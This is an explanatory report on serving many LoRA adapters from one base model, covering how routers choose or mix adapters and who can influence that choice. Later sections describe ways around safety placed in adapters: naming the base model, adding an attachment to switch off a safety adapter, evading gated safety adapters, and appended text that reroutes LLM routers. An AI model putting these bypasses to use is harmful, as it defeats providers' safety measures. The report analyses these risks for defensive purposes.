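# Safety risks of dynamic adapter routing and multi-tenant adapter serving

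## What does it mean to serve many adapters from one model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that build on these models usually want a specialized version. A bank wants answers about its own cards, a clinic wants letters in its own format, and a game studio wants a character with a consistent personality. Fine-tuning produces these variants by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The model they all start from is called the base model. It has normally been through safety training, in which developers train it to refuse dangerous requests.

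Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, so each variant is a complete new model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, one copy takes about 350 gigabytes, and a hundred variants take about 35 terabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction for each variant. For GPT-3, each correction could be as small as 35 megabytes, so a hundred corrections plus the shared base model take about 354 gigabytes.

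Such a correction is called an adapter, and the most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A provider, meaning an organisation that runs models for others, can now keep one base model on its accelerator chips (GPUs) and apply a different adapter for each customer, or tenant. This costs little, but it complicates safety. The provider may have tested the base model thoroughly, but users interact with the base model combined with an adapter that somebody else may have made.

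### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers x, which represents the token it is working on, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get an output h. LoRA adds a second term:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then x is a column of k numbers and h is a column of d numbers. A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. Multiplying x by A reduces k numbers to r, and multiplying the result by B expands it to d numbers, which are added to Wx entry by entry. BA therefore has the same shape as W, but it can't represent every possible change to W because its output is computed from only r numbers. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that useful changes would fit within this limit. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of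 one or two could be enough, where the full rank was 12,288.

Take a matrix of 4096 by 4096. It holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. At rank 16, A holds 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers and B holds the same, so the adapter needs 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant that sets how strongly the adapter acts. The formula above folds that constant into B.)

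A small adapter file can change a model's behaviour substantially. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it did so even at rank 1. It did worse when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity. Safety training happens in the same late stage of training that these experiments imitate, so an adapter's small size is no reason to expect it to leave refusals intact.

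### Merged and unmerged serving

A provider can apply an adapter in two ways. In merged serving, it computes W + BA once and stores the result in place of W. This adds no work per token, which was one of LoRA's original selling points, but that copy of the weights can serve only one adapter at a time. To serve a second adapter, the provider needs either another copy or a swap, in which it subtracts BA and adds the other adapter's product. The swap is quick, but tenants with different adapters still can't use the same copy simultaneously.

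Serving requests one at a time wastes GPU capacity, because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token and can use a single read for many requests. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on short texts, generating one token took 11 milliseconds for a single request, and generating one token for each of 32 batched requests took 13 milliseconds. But requests can be batched this way only if they use the same weights.

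Unmerged serving gets around this. The engine leaves W as it is, computes Wx for the whole batch at once and works out each request's BAx on the side. The extra cost is about r(d + k) multiplications per token for each matrix the adapter touches, or 131,072 on top of 16.8 million in the example above. Hu and colleagues had mentioned the possibility in 2021, for cases where speed did not matter much. Two systems from late 2023 made it practical. Chen and colleagues wrote a GPU routine that handles many different adapters in one operation, and they reported twelve times the throughput of existing serving systems at a cost of 2 milliseconds per token. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, kept adapters in ordinary main memory and fetched only those the current batch needed, which let one GPU serve thousands of them. (Both papers write the extra term as xAB, with the names of the two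 matrices swapped.)

The size of these speed-ups deserves some caution. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed papers on 62 serving systems and found that the most popular baseline, nominally a single engine, covered at least five different set-ups, so nobody can rank the reported gains. Production engines have still adopted the basic design, with batching routines and adapter caches of the kind these two systems introduced.

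Merging still makes sense for very busy adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a firm, called Company X, with more than a thousand adapters in production. For one model in one region, the top five adapters received over 70% of requests, enough to justify merging them and giving them dedicated servers. A merged adapter computes the same function as an unmerged one, apart from rounding, so merging doesn't make an unsafe adapter safer. However, a server that keeps adapters unmerged can switch between them in milliseconds without storing the combined model as a file that somebody could inspect.

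### Three requests in one batch

Suppose the bank, the clinic and the game studio all share one GPU, and each sends a request at the same moment.

The engine must first identify which adapter each request needs. According to *LoRA Adapters*, the user guide for the popular open-source engine vLLM, the caller puts the adapter's name in the field that would otherwise hold a model's name. An adapter therefore looks like a separate model to the caller.

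Next the engine needs the weights. Suppose the bank's adapter is resident, meaning it is already in GPU memory. The clinic's adapter is in main memory, so the engine copies it into a free GPU slot. Chen and colleagues put the time to copy a whole adapter at around 2 milliseconds, compared with around 30 for one generation step. In their system, the GPU continues its current work during the copy, and the clinic's request joins the batch at the next step. The studio's adapter may still be on a disk or a remote server, and loading it from there takes longer. The number of GPU slots is configurable. vLLM allows one adapter per batch by default, so the provider would have to raise the limit to three to serve these tenants in the same batch.

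In the prefill stage the model processes a whole prompt at once, and in the decode stage it produces the answer token by token. At each matrix, the engine computes Wx for all three tenants' tokens together, then adds each tenant's BAx only to that tenant's tokens, so the results stay separate. *LoRA Serving*, the guide to another open-source engine, SGLang, shows a batch containing the same request twice, for three countries and their capitals. The copy with an adapter returned France, Japan and Brazil, and the copy without one returned the United States, Japan and Australia.

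Adapters that share a server affect each other's speed more than each other's content. Jaiswal and colleagues found that when a rank-8 adapter ran alongside a rank-128 adapter, the 95th-percentile wait for a first token on rank-8 requests was 84% longer than on a server with only rank-8 traffic. This happens because the GPU routines size their work to the largest rank in the batch.

While the model reads and writes, the engine also fills the KV cache. For every token, each attention layer computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. The engine stores them because recomputing them for the whole conversation at every step would be far too slow. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of requests. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts it at tens of gigabytes per session for long documents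 and long conversations. Adapters take up space in the same memory, leaving less for the cache. Sheng and colleagues manage both in one pool of equal-sized pages, where a rank-16 adapter matrix takes as many pages as a cache table covering sixteen tokens.

An engine generally cannot reuse one adapter's cached keys and values for another, even when the text is identical. If the clinic's adapter changes the matrices that compute keys and values, or anything in an earlier layer, the same text produces different keys and values than it would under the bank's adapter. Engines often reuse cache blocks when a new prompt begins with the same text as an old one, so they need a way to keep adapters separate. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes identifying each block by a hash of its tokens, all the tokens before them and extra values such as the adapter's identifier. Including the identifier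 should prevent a request to the clinic's adapter from matching blocks cached for the bank's, while still allowing reuse between requests to the same adapter. Reuse also makes some responses faster than others, and another tenant may be able to measure the difference.

When the bank's answer is complete, its request leaves the batch and its cache blocks return to the free list, though their contents remain reusable until the engine needs the space. The adapter also stays on the GPU in case the bank sends another request. If a fourth tenant sends a request when every slot is full, vLLM evicts the least recently used adapter. The copy in main memory remains until that store fills up too. A provider can exempt an adapter from eviction by pinning it, but pinning every slot would lock out all other tenants, so SGLang always keeps one slot unpinned.

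### How many adapters there are

Kliukovkin's 62 systems are mostly research prototypes, and half date from 2026. Among the 47 with a reported adapter count, the median main test used only 20 adapters, and only four used a thousand or more.

Public adapters are far more numerous. On 24 November 2026, Kliukovkin listed the adapters for seven widely used base models on Hugging Face, the main public hub for model files, and found 7,051 with a valid LoRA configuration. The median rank was 16. Three quarters of the adapters modified all seven of the main matrices in each transformer block, and the median file for a base model of 8 billion weights was 160 mebibytes. This matches the expected size of a rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, which holds about 42 million numbers at four bytes each.

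The top 1% of adapters accounted for 30% of the previous month's downloads, and the top 10% accounted for 51%. These figures are an imperfect guide to usage, because downloads are not requests, ten authors account for 32% of the sample, and Kliukovkin did not remove duplicates. But the production figures from Company X are also heavily skewed. If this skew is typical, a fault in one popular adapter would reach many users, while a fault in one of the thousands of rarely used adapters could go unnoticed for a long time.

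Security is nearly absent from this literature. Only one of the 62 systems was designed with trust as a goal, and it protects the privacy of intermediate results when the computation is split between machines. None of the systems addresses whether to admit an adapter from an untrusted source.

### Who controls what

Three parties shape each answer. The user controls the prompt and, in most systems, the adapter name, although the tenant's application often fills in the name for the user. The adapter supplier, who may be the tenant, the provider or a stranger on a public hub, controls the training data, the rank, the choice of matrices and the values in A and B. The provider controls the base model, the engine, the list of available adapters and any filters around them. It can also set coarse limits on the adapters. In vLLM, for example, an operator can cap the rank and restrict which matrices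 adapters may modify, though the documentation describes both as performance and memory settings.

Who or what chooses the adapter depends on the system's design. In almost all the systems Kliukovkin studied, the request specifies the adapter, so the provider knows which adapter will run before any computation starts and can check whether the caller is allowed to use it.

In other systems, a router picks the adapter from a set of candidates. Kliukovkin identifies three serving systems that do this, EdgeLoRA, ME-Switch and MoLoRA, and MoLoRA makes a new choice for every token. vLLM supports a very simple version, in which a provider can register an adapter that switches on whenever a request contains audio. In all of these systems, the content of a request helps determine which weights process it, so a user can influence the choice without naming an adapter.

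A system can also mix several adapters for the same request. With two of them, the layer computes

h = Wx + w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x

where w₁ and w₂ set the strength of each. DyMerge-LoRA, another system in Kliukovkin's collection, combines adapters in this general way on the GPU while it serves requests. It is easy to confuse mixing with the shared batch described above, but there each token passes through only one tenant's adapter. Here two suppliers' changes act on the same token in the same matrix. vLLM's documented interface avoids the situation by allowing one adapter per prompt: if a request contains two kinds of media and each has its own registered adapter, the engine applies neither. Where a system does mix, two rank-16 adapters add up to a single change of rank up to 32, which neither supplier may ever have trained or tested.

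## How is the adapter for a request chosen or mixed?

Every method for choosing or mixing adapters ends in the same arithmetic. The system gives each adapter in the candidate set (the adapters available for a request) a strength g, and the request then runs through the matrix

W + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢ

where the sum covers the whole candidate set. Setting one g to 1 and the others to 0 selects a single adapter. If two or more differ from zero, the result is a composition: a request that gets 0.7 of a legal adapter and 0.3 of a medical one runs through W + 0.7B₁A₁ + 0.3B₂A₂. The methods differ in where the strengths come from and in how often the system works them out again.

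Most of the methods come from researchers trying to improve answer quality rather than from people who run servers. Kliukovkin notes that this literature measures quality and leaves out the overhead selection would add to a serving system. The tests described below use between four and about 1,500 adapters and run on benchmark questions instead of live traffic.

### Names and input types

When a request names its adapter, the caller sets g, usually to "on". In llama.cpp, another open-source engine, a request can also set the adapter's scale, which lets the caller choose the value of g. According to Kliukovkin, that engine doesn't batch requests with different adapter configurations together, so the extra control slows serving.

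A server can choose an adapter by the customer's identity instead of by name. *MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) describes a design in which the customer account and the type of each token (text, image, audio or video) together determine the adapter. With 64 customers and 4 types, a single deployment covers 256 combinations.

Routing by input type is a simple lookup. Some models, such as Granite Speech, need their own adapter whenever a request contains a particular type of input. vLLM supports default adapters for this, so the caller doesn't have to inspect each request and name the adapter when necessary. Shah and Wagle do the lookup for every token. In some models, text and image tokens occupy separate ranges of the vocabulary, so the router can tell a token's type from its number, and it needs only three comparisons to distinguish four types. This fails for models that pass images through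 a separate encoder, because their image tokens have no range of their own. The method also can't recognise subject matter. For example, the word "function" has the same number in a computer program and in a calculus problem.

### Similarity to stored examples

A system can route by subject by comparing the request with examples of what each adapter is for. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

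LoRARetriever, from 2024, trains an encoder that places requests and adapters in the same space, and it retrieves the adapters nearest to the request. It represents each adapter by samples of that adapter's training data. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, object that suppliers of public adapters often withhold this data. Their system, LoRAuter, uses a catalogue of tasks instead:

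1. The operator collects a small set of questions with known answers for each task, such as translation or sentiment classification.
2. The system tests the adapters on each set and records the best one for that task. A tournament drops weak adapters early, which cuts the testing cost by more than half.
3. It embeds a few questions from each set and averages them, so that one list of numbers represents the task.
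4. When a request arrives, the system embeds it, finds the most similar tasks, and combines their adapters, with more weight for closer matches.

On a benchmark of 48 tasks with one adapter each, LoRAuter reached 101.2% of the score that comes from always using the adapter trained for the task. On tasks with no matching adapter, it beat LoRARetriever by 5.2 percentage points. When Dhasade and colleagues replaced the 48 adapters with a noisy public collection of more than 1,500 from Hugging Face, performance stayed competitive. But an adapter enters the catalogue based on its score on a small test set, and that score doesn't measure how the adapter behaves on anything else.

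*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) compares a request with sample texts from each adapter's training data after both have passed through the adapter. For each adapter, it averages the inputs to a given matrix across the sample texts, multiplies the average by BA, and stores the direction of the result as a prototype. A new request goes through the same steps. The adapter gets a high score if the request's result points the same way as the prototype, because the adapter is then treating the request much as it treats its own training data.

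LoRAWeaver chooses adapters independently at every adapted matrix. Its tests on Llama-2-7B used 64 such matrices and 48 adapters. Even if each matrix took only one adapter, there would be 48⁶⁴ possible models, a number with 108 digits.

On that model, with every adapter available, LoRAWeaver averaged 50.2 points, compared with 52.1 for LoRARetriever and 58.2 for the adapter trained on the task. On the larger Llama-2-13B, LoRAWeaver outscored LoRARetriever by 56.9 to 54.6. When D Souza and colleagues removed the adapter trained on each question's task, LoRAWeaver outscored LoRARetriever on both models.

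### The size of an adapter's response

Other methods need only the adapters' weights when a request arrives, not examples. The correction BAx is a list of numbers, and its norm ‖BAx‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) measures how strongly the adapter changes the current token. Neural networks tend to respond more strongly to inputs that resemble their training data, so a router can pick the adapter whose correction has the largest norm.

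*SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) turns this idea into an exact problem: for an input x, find the adapter i with the largest ‖BᵢAᵢx‖, using little compute. It is meant for organisations that keep data in separate compartments and give each user only the adapters that user may see. A router trained on data from all the compartments could leak some of it, whereas a rule based on norms needs no router training. The S in SEQR stands for "secure", which here refers to confidentiality, not resistance to manipulation.

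The direct approach takes a lot of computation. For one token at one matrix with d = k = 4096, a rank-8 adapter's correction takes 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 multiplications. Corrections from 1,000 adapters take about 66 million, about four times as many as the base matrix itself requires.

Arrow, an earlier method, uses singular value decomposition to find the input direction that each adapter's matrix stretches most, and stores only that direction. It then picks the adapter whose stored direction lines up best with x, which takes 4 million multiplications for 1,000 adapters. But it ignores the size of the stretch and all the other directions, so it can miss the adapter with the longest correction.

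Fleshman and Van Durme prove this with a small example. Adapter C stretches the direction (1, 0) by 2 and the direction (0, 1) by 1. Adapter D stretches the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 by 3 and the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, by 1. The input (1, 0) lines up perfectly with C's main direction, which gives C an Arrow score of 1, and only partly with D's, which gives D a score of 0.71. Arrow therefore picks C, even though D's correction is larger, with a length of √5, or about 2.24, compared with 2 for C. D's larger stretch more than makes up for its poorer alignment.

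SpectR keeps all the directions and their stretching factors. It always finds the longest correction, but this takes 33 million multiplications. LAG uses Arrow to shortlist adapters (20 in this example) and SpectR to choose from them, which takes 5 million multiplications in total.

SEQR gets the exact answer for 64,000. It requires all adapters to share the same matrix A, which the trainer fills with random numbers and never changes, so that only B differs. The router then proceeds as follows:

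1. It computes z = Ax once. Every adapter can use this result, a list of only r numbers.
2. Before any requests arrive, the system has split each Bᵢ into a product QᵢRᵢ (the QR decomposition). Qᵢ is a tall matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and Rᵢ is a small square matrix, r by r.
3. Multiplying by Qᵢ can't change a vector's length. Therefore ‖BᵢAx‖ = ‖QᵢRᵢz‖ = ‖Rᵢz‖, and the router can skip Qᵢ when it scores the adapters.
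4. It computes Rᵢz for every adapter, which takes 8 × 8 = 64 multiplications each.
5. It multiplies by Qᵢ only for the winner, to get the full correction.

Step 1 costs another 32,768 multiplications, but the server would need that product anyway to apply an adapter.

SEQR requires adapters to share an A matrix. Adapters from a public hub come with their own A matrices, so SEQR suits a provider that controls how its adapters are trained. Sharing A seems to do little harm to the adapters. Across ten language tasks, Fleshman and Van Durme found almost the same average accuracy with shared and separate A matrices, and the largest gap on any task was 2 percentage points.

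Sharing did disturb the norms. One adapter, trained to classify encyclopedia entries, produced the longest average correction on every dataset, whether or not the text had anything to do with encyclopedias. Picking the longest correction would have favoured it everywhere. The remedy is to judge each adapter by its own standards:

score = (norm − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation describe the adapter's norms on its own training data, and the system estimates them in advance.

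Suppose adapter 1 produces a norm of 3.0 on some token, and its norms on its training data average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adapter 2 produces a norm of 4.0 on the same token, and its norms on its training data average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The raw rule picks adapter 2 because it has the larger norm. The calibrated rule instead compares how many standard deviations each norm is above or below that adapter's training average. Adapter 1 scores (3.0 − 2.0)/0.5 = 2 and adapter 2 scores (4.0 − 5.0)/1.0 = −1, so the calibrated rule picks adapter 1.

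This correction is slightly at odds with the proof. SEQR is guaranteed to find the largest norm because it computes every norm exactly, but the calibrated router is designed to pick a different adapter when the scores and norms point to different ones. Its choice also depends on two extra numbers per adapter, which come from the adapter's training data.

Experiments suggest that choosing the norm-maximising adapter, the one with the longest correction, is only loosely connected to good answers. Fleshman and Van Durme tested the routers with ten adapters on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and expressed each score as a percentage of what the correct adapter achieves. SEQR reached 93.5%, LAG 92.9% and Arrow 90.9%, while averaging all ten adapters gave 67.5%. The gap between SEQR and LAG was small enough to be chance (p = 0.096). Arrow scored 2.6 points below SEQR, although it found the norm-maximising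 adapter for just 16% of tokens, compared with 10% for random guessing.

D Souza and colleagues argue that the direction of the correction matters more than its length. In their tests with every adapter available, SpectR averaged 48.2 on the 7B model and 46.7 on the 13B model, compared with 50.2 and 56.9 for LoRAWeaver. They did not test SEQR.

Two related methods measure the response differently. In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2026) select and merge adapters separately for each request, using either norms or the uncertainty of the model's output. In *qa-FLoRA*, Shukla, Sriram and colleagues (2026) set each adapter's strength by how much it shifts the model's next-word predictions. They report gains of about 7% to 10% over other methods that need no training. In the comparison by D Souza and colleagues, qa-FLoRA trailed SpectR on the 7B model and beat it on the 13B model. Because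 the ranking changed between models, a provider would have to test the methods on its own adapters.

### Learned gates

A gate is a small neural network trained to set the adapters' strengths. The design comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain built-in sub-networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Shah and Wagle's gate, MoLoRA, has two layers with 64 units between them. For each token, it produces one score per adapter, keeps the k highest, and converts them into positive strengths that add up to 1. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token and four adapters, this gate has about 262,000 weights, far fewer than the model itself.

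The experiment used four adapters trained for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. The adapters covered grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, logic and science. With these adapters and the gate, the model beat Qwen3-8B on all four reasoning benchmarks, by 2.1% to 14%.

Most of that gain probably comes from the adapters, not the gate, because Shah and Wagle compare a small model with specialised training to a larger one without it, and each benchmark corresponds to one of the adapters. Their example of an answer that needs several adapters is Python code that solves a differential equation, but none of the four benchmarks tests that kind of mixture. They also found that the gate matched a set-up in which a person assigns the best adapter to each domain. This is good evidence that the gate can recognise a domain, but not that switching adapters in the middle of an answer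 improves the answer.

The gate in *LD-MoLE* also sets how many adapters each token gets in each layer. The gate in *AdaFuse* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes one gating decision per token before the model processes it, then uses that decision in every layer.

Gates are less convenient when the collection of adapters changes. Shah and Wagle's design allows new adapters to be added without retraining the existing ones, which they present as a strength. But their gate has one output per adapter, so a fifth adapter needs a fifth output, which has to be trained. D Souza and colleagues criticize trained routers in general for the same reason. Methods based on examples or norms are therefore better suited to a provider whose tenants upload adapters every day.

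### Mixing per request, per token and at run time

A router usually converts its adapter scores into strengths with a softmax, which makes each strength positive and their total 1. A temperature setting controls how evenly the total is divided. Suppose two adapters have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to a request. Multiplying the scores by 5 before the softmax gives strengths of 0.73 and 0.27, which mixes the two adapters. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.98 and 0.02, which nearly selects the first adapter alone. Changing this one number in a configuration file can therefore produce quite different models from the same router and adapters.

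It also matters what the system adds up. The formula at the start of this section adds the products BᵢAᵢ. LoraHub, a system from 2023, adds the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplies the sums. With two adapters this gives

(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) = w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last term combines one adapter's B matrix with the other's A matrix, and neither supplier trained those matrices to work together. Dhasade and colleagues avoid such cross terms by mixing the adapters' outputs instead, and they cite earlier findings that this performs better.

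In request-level mixing, the system sets the adapters' strengths once and uses them for every token in the request. LoRAWeaver works this way, though its strengths differ from matrix to matrix. A provider could in principle record the strengths and later rebuild the exact model that produced an answer.

Token-level mixing resets how much each adapter contributes for every token. In MoLoRA, one word of an answer may pass through the mathematics adapter and the next through the logic adapter. Even when each token uses only one adapter, the adapters' effects still mix, because a token processed with one adapter attends to keys and values in the KV cache that the model computed for earlier tokens with another.

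Shah and Wagle's main practical argument for token-level routing is speed. If a sequence contains four types of token and the engine can apply only one adapter per pass, it has to process the sequence four times. Routing each token separately needs only one pass, which reduced the time from 5.88 to 1.43 milliseconds in their test of the adapter computation. There was no gain when every request used the same adapter.

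A provider that expects certain combinations of adapters can prepare them in advance. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side, and A₁ on top of A₂, gives a single adapter whose product is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and an ordinary engine can serve it. Scaling B₁ and B₂ first sets the strength of each adapter. Preparing every combination is harder, because a hundred adapters form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples even with fixed strengths.

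Run-time fusion, as in DyMerge-LoRA, avoids the need to merge adapters in advance. Kliukovkin describes an evaluation of that system against vLLM, with each combination of adapters merged beforehand into a single higher-rank adapter. For each token, AdaFuse uses a single GPU operation to merge the selected adapters into the base model's weights. Li and colleagues report that this cut text generation time by a factor of more than 2.4 compared with earlier designs of this kind, at similar accuracy. However, AdaFuse serves one model with its own internal adapters, not a collection of adapters from many tenants.

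### Adapters generated from text

The adapters discussed so far existed before the request arrived. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's weights, can create a new adapter in response to the request.

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypernetwork that generates an adapter from a description of a task in ordinary language. In a single pass, without a training run for the new task, it outputs a pair of matrices, A and B, for every layer that the adapter modifies (*PRISP*, 2026). After the hypernetwork had learned from nine existing adapters, the adapters it generated matched the originals on the corresponding tests, and it could also produce useful adapters for tasks it had never seen. Sakana AI, the company behind the method, presents it as a way for people without technical skills to specialise a model.

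*Doc-to-LoRA*, by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), turns a document into an adapter, so the model can answer questions about the text without having it in the prompt. The base model first reads the document. At each layer, the hypernetwork condenses the resulting numbers, however many there are, into r short lists and turns each list into one row of A and one column of B. In the main experiments, r was 8 and the hypernetwork had 309 million weights.

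The system splits a long document into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, makes an adapter for each chunk, and joins them by the same stacking that merges two ordinary adapters. Four chunks give an adapter of rank 32. Joining the chunk adapters is also composition, although they all come from one document.

On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model scored 82.5% as well as a model with the passage in its prompt. Creating the adapter took less than a second, compared with 40 seconds or more for methods that train one for each document. The memory savings are large as well. To answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model needed over 12 gigabytes of extra memory, and the adapted model needed less than 50 megabytes. (The accuracy doesn't hold up at that length. In a test that hid a four-digit number in filler text, results were close to perfect up to about 40,000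 tokens and then declined.)

Such an adapter can carry instructions as well as facts. Charakorn and colleagues tried putting the question into the adapter and leaving the document in the prompt, although they had trained the hypernetwork only on documents. On average, the answers contained 59% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 74% in the normal arrangement and 19% for a model without the document. The answers were also wordy, but some of the instruction had evidently reached the weights.

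The same paper describes safety prompts as prime candidates for this conversion, since they otherwise take up space in every conversation. Its main experiments cover fact retrieval, question answering and image classification, so they don't show how well a safety prompt would work after conversion. A loss like the one on SQuAD would be more serious for a safety prompt than for a reading test.

*MoEGen* (2026) generates an adapter for each input instead of storing finished ones. A router picks from a set of short codes, and a hypernetwork generates the adapter from the selected codes.

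When adapters are stored, a provider can list and examine in advance every adapter the router might choose. It cannot list them all when a hypernetwork generates adapters from text, because there are as many possible adapters as possible texts. Whoever writes the text is in effect supplying the adapter. The table below lists what information determines the result for each method and who provides it.

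| Method | What the choice depends on | Who supplies that information |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | The adapter's name and, in llama.cpp, its strength | The user or the tenant's application |
| Default adapter by input type | Whether the request contains audio, images or another registered type | The user sends the input; the provider registers the adapters |
| LoRARetriever | Similarity between the request and samples of each adapter's training data | The user; the adapter supplier; whoever trains the encoder |
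| LoRAuter | Similarity between the request and stored tasks, plus each adapter's test scores | The user; the provider, who picks the test questions; the adapter supplier, through the weights |
| LoRAWeaver | Whether the adapter's correction points the same way as its stored prototype | The user; the adapter supplier, through the weights and sample texts |
| Arrow | Alignment between the token and the direction that the adapter stretches most | The user; the adapter supplier, through the weights |
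| SpectR and LAG | Length of the adapter's correction (LAG first makes a shortlist with Arrow) | The user; the adapter supplier, through the weights |
| SEQR | Length of the correction relative to the adapter's own mean and standard deviation | The user; the adapter supplier, through B and the training data; whoever sets the shared A |
| Learned gate (MoLoRA) | The gate's score for each token | The user; whoever trains the gate and selects its training data |
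| Text-to-LoRA | A description of the task | Whoever writes the description; whoever trains the hypernetwork |
| Doc-to-LoRA | The content of a document | Whoever writes or uploads the document; whoever trains the hypernetwork |

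## Who can influence that choice?

On servers that let requests name an adapter, the simplest way to influence the choice is to name the one you want. The server runs that adapter unless something checks whether the caller may use it. Callers may not need to guess the names, because vLLM can list every model on a server. In its documentation, each adapter appears in that list with its name, base model and file location. The documentation describes no permission check for individual adapters. A provider with several tenants has to add one, or a developer at the game studio could request the bank's adapter.

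The list also contains the base model, so a caller can choose to run no adapter. In llama.cpp, a request can set an adapter's strength, and a strength of 0 has the same effect. This matters for safety mainly when some of the safety training is in the adapter. For example, the base model might answer questions about lethal doses because pharmacists need the information, while the clinic has trained its adapter to refuse them. Anyone who can edit the adapter field could then get the answers.

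Patients who use the clinic's chat window usually can't edit that field, because the clinic's application fills it in. They have more influence when the system chooses an adapter based on what they write in a request.

### Switching an adapter off with an attachment

vLLM's default adapters show how little skill this can take. Suppose a provider registers one for audio and another for images. Because vLLM applies neither when a request calls for both, a user can switch the audio adapter off by attaching a picture to a recording. It doesn't matter what the picture shows.

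In the examples in vLLM's documentation, the adapter helps the model handle a type of input, so losing it should mainly make the answers worse. The same rule would be more dangerous if the model's safety behaviour depended on the adapter. Suppose a provider finds that its base model refuses a dangerous request when it is written but answers it when it is spoken, and trains the audio adapter to refuse both. Any user could then bypass that training by adding an attachment. A safer rule would reject the request, or fall back on an adapter that the provider has tested with both types of input.

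### Adapters that carry the safety behaviour

Researchers have started to put safety behaviour into adapters. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a small gate that reads the base model's internal state after the prompt and gives the prompt a risk score g between 0 and 1. The model then answers with W + gBA, where BA is an adapter trained to refuse or redirect harmful requests. The gate computes g once, before the answer begins, and the same value applies to every token.

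The gate exists because safety training that is always on can reduce a model's other abilities. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an always-on safety adapter lowered accuracy in grade-school math from 75.1% to 66.7%, while the gated version kept it at 73.5%. The gated version was also nearly as safe on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It gave harmful answers 0.5% of the time, compared with 0% for the always-on adapter and 32.25% for the base model.

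When g is 0, the model is exactly the base model, so a harmful prompt that gets a very low score is processed by a model with the 32.25% rate. *CLEAR* lists this as a limitation. The gate also makes mistakes on prompts that aren't designed to fool it. In tests on four Qwen2.5 models, the chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one was 78% for the smallest model and 96% for the largest.

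*CLEAR* reports the closest published test to a direct attack on an adapter gate, but a user of a hosted model couldn't carry out the same attack by typing prompts. The attacker had full access to Gemma-2-2B-it and made small changes to its activations, at one of three depths, while it processed 100 harmful prompts. At the three depths, the attack succeeded 0%, 7.1% and 18.4% of the time against the gated system, and 54%, 48% and 31% of the time against the always-on adapter. The attack aimed to produce harmful answers, not a low gate score, and the gated system had an additional defence whose strength depended on the gate. The result is encouraging for the system as a whole but doesn't show whether a carefully worded prompt could keep g low.

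Other designs check for risk more than once. In *SafeRI* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, a detector examines the model's state before each token. If the state looks risky, the detector switches a safety adapter fully on and keeps it on for a window of further tokens. To avoid the adapter, a user would have to keep the detector from triggering throughout the answer, not just on the prompt.

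*MidPO* (2025) trains one adapter for safety and one for helpfulness, with a router between them. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on its router. It trains 18 adapters on harmful answers, each covering one subject such as cybercrime, and then trains a router on 800 answers that are both safe and informative. The router picks two adapters for every token at every layer. An AI judge rated 90.8% of the resulting answers safe, compared with 17.4% for the original Mistral-7B. None of the adapters had any safety training, so the improvement depends entirely on how the router combines them. If an input changed the router's choices, the router would still be choosing among adapters trained on harmful answers.

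### Attacks on routers that choose between models

The best evidence that users can influence a router's choice through what they write comes from systems that choose between whole models rather than adapters. These routers estimate each question's difficulty, then send hard questions to a strong, expensive model and easy ones to a weaker, cheaper one.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source routers, calibrated to send about half of all questions to the strong model. The attacker added the same short text to every question. With full access to the router, the attacker redirected between 73% and 100% of the weak model's questions to the strong model, depending on the router and the benchmark. No question moved in the opposite direction. Text prepared against one router also worked on others, and commercial routers were also vulnerable.

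Shafran and colleagues write that an attacker may want to run up somebody else's bill or to get a better model than they have paid for. If an application charges 1 cent per question and the strong model costs 3 cents, each question redirected to it gives the attacker 2 cents' worth of service for free.

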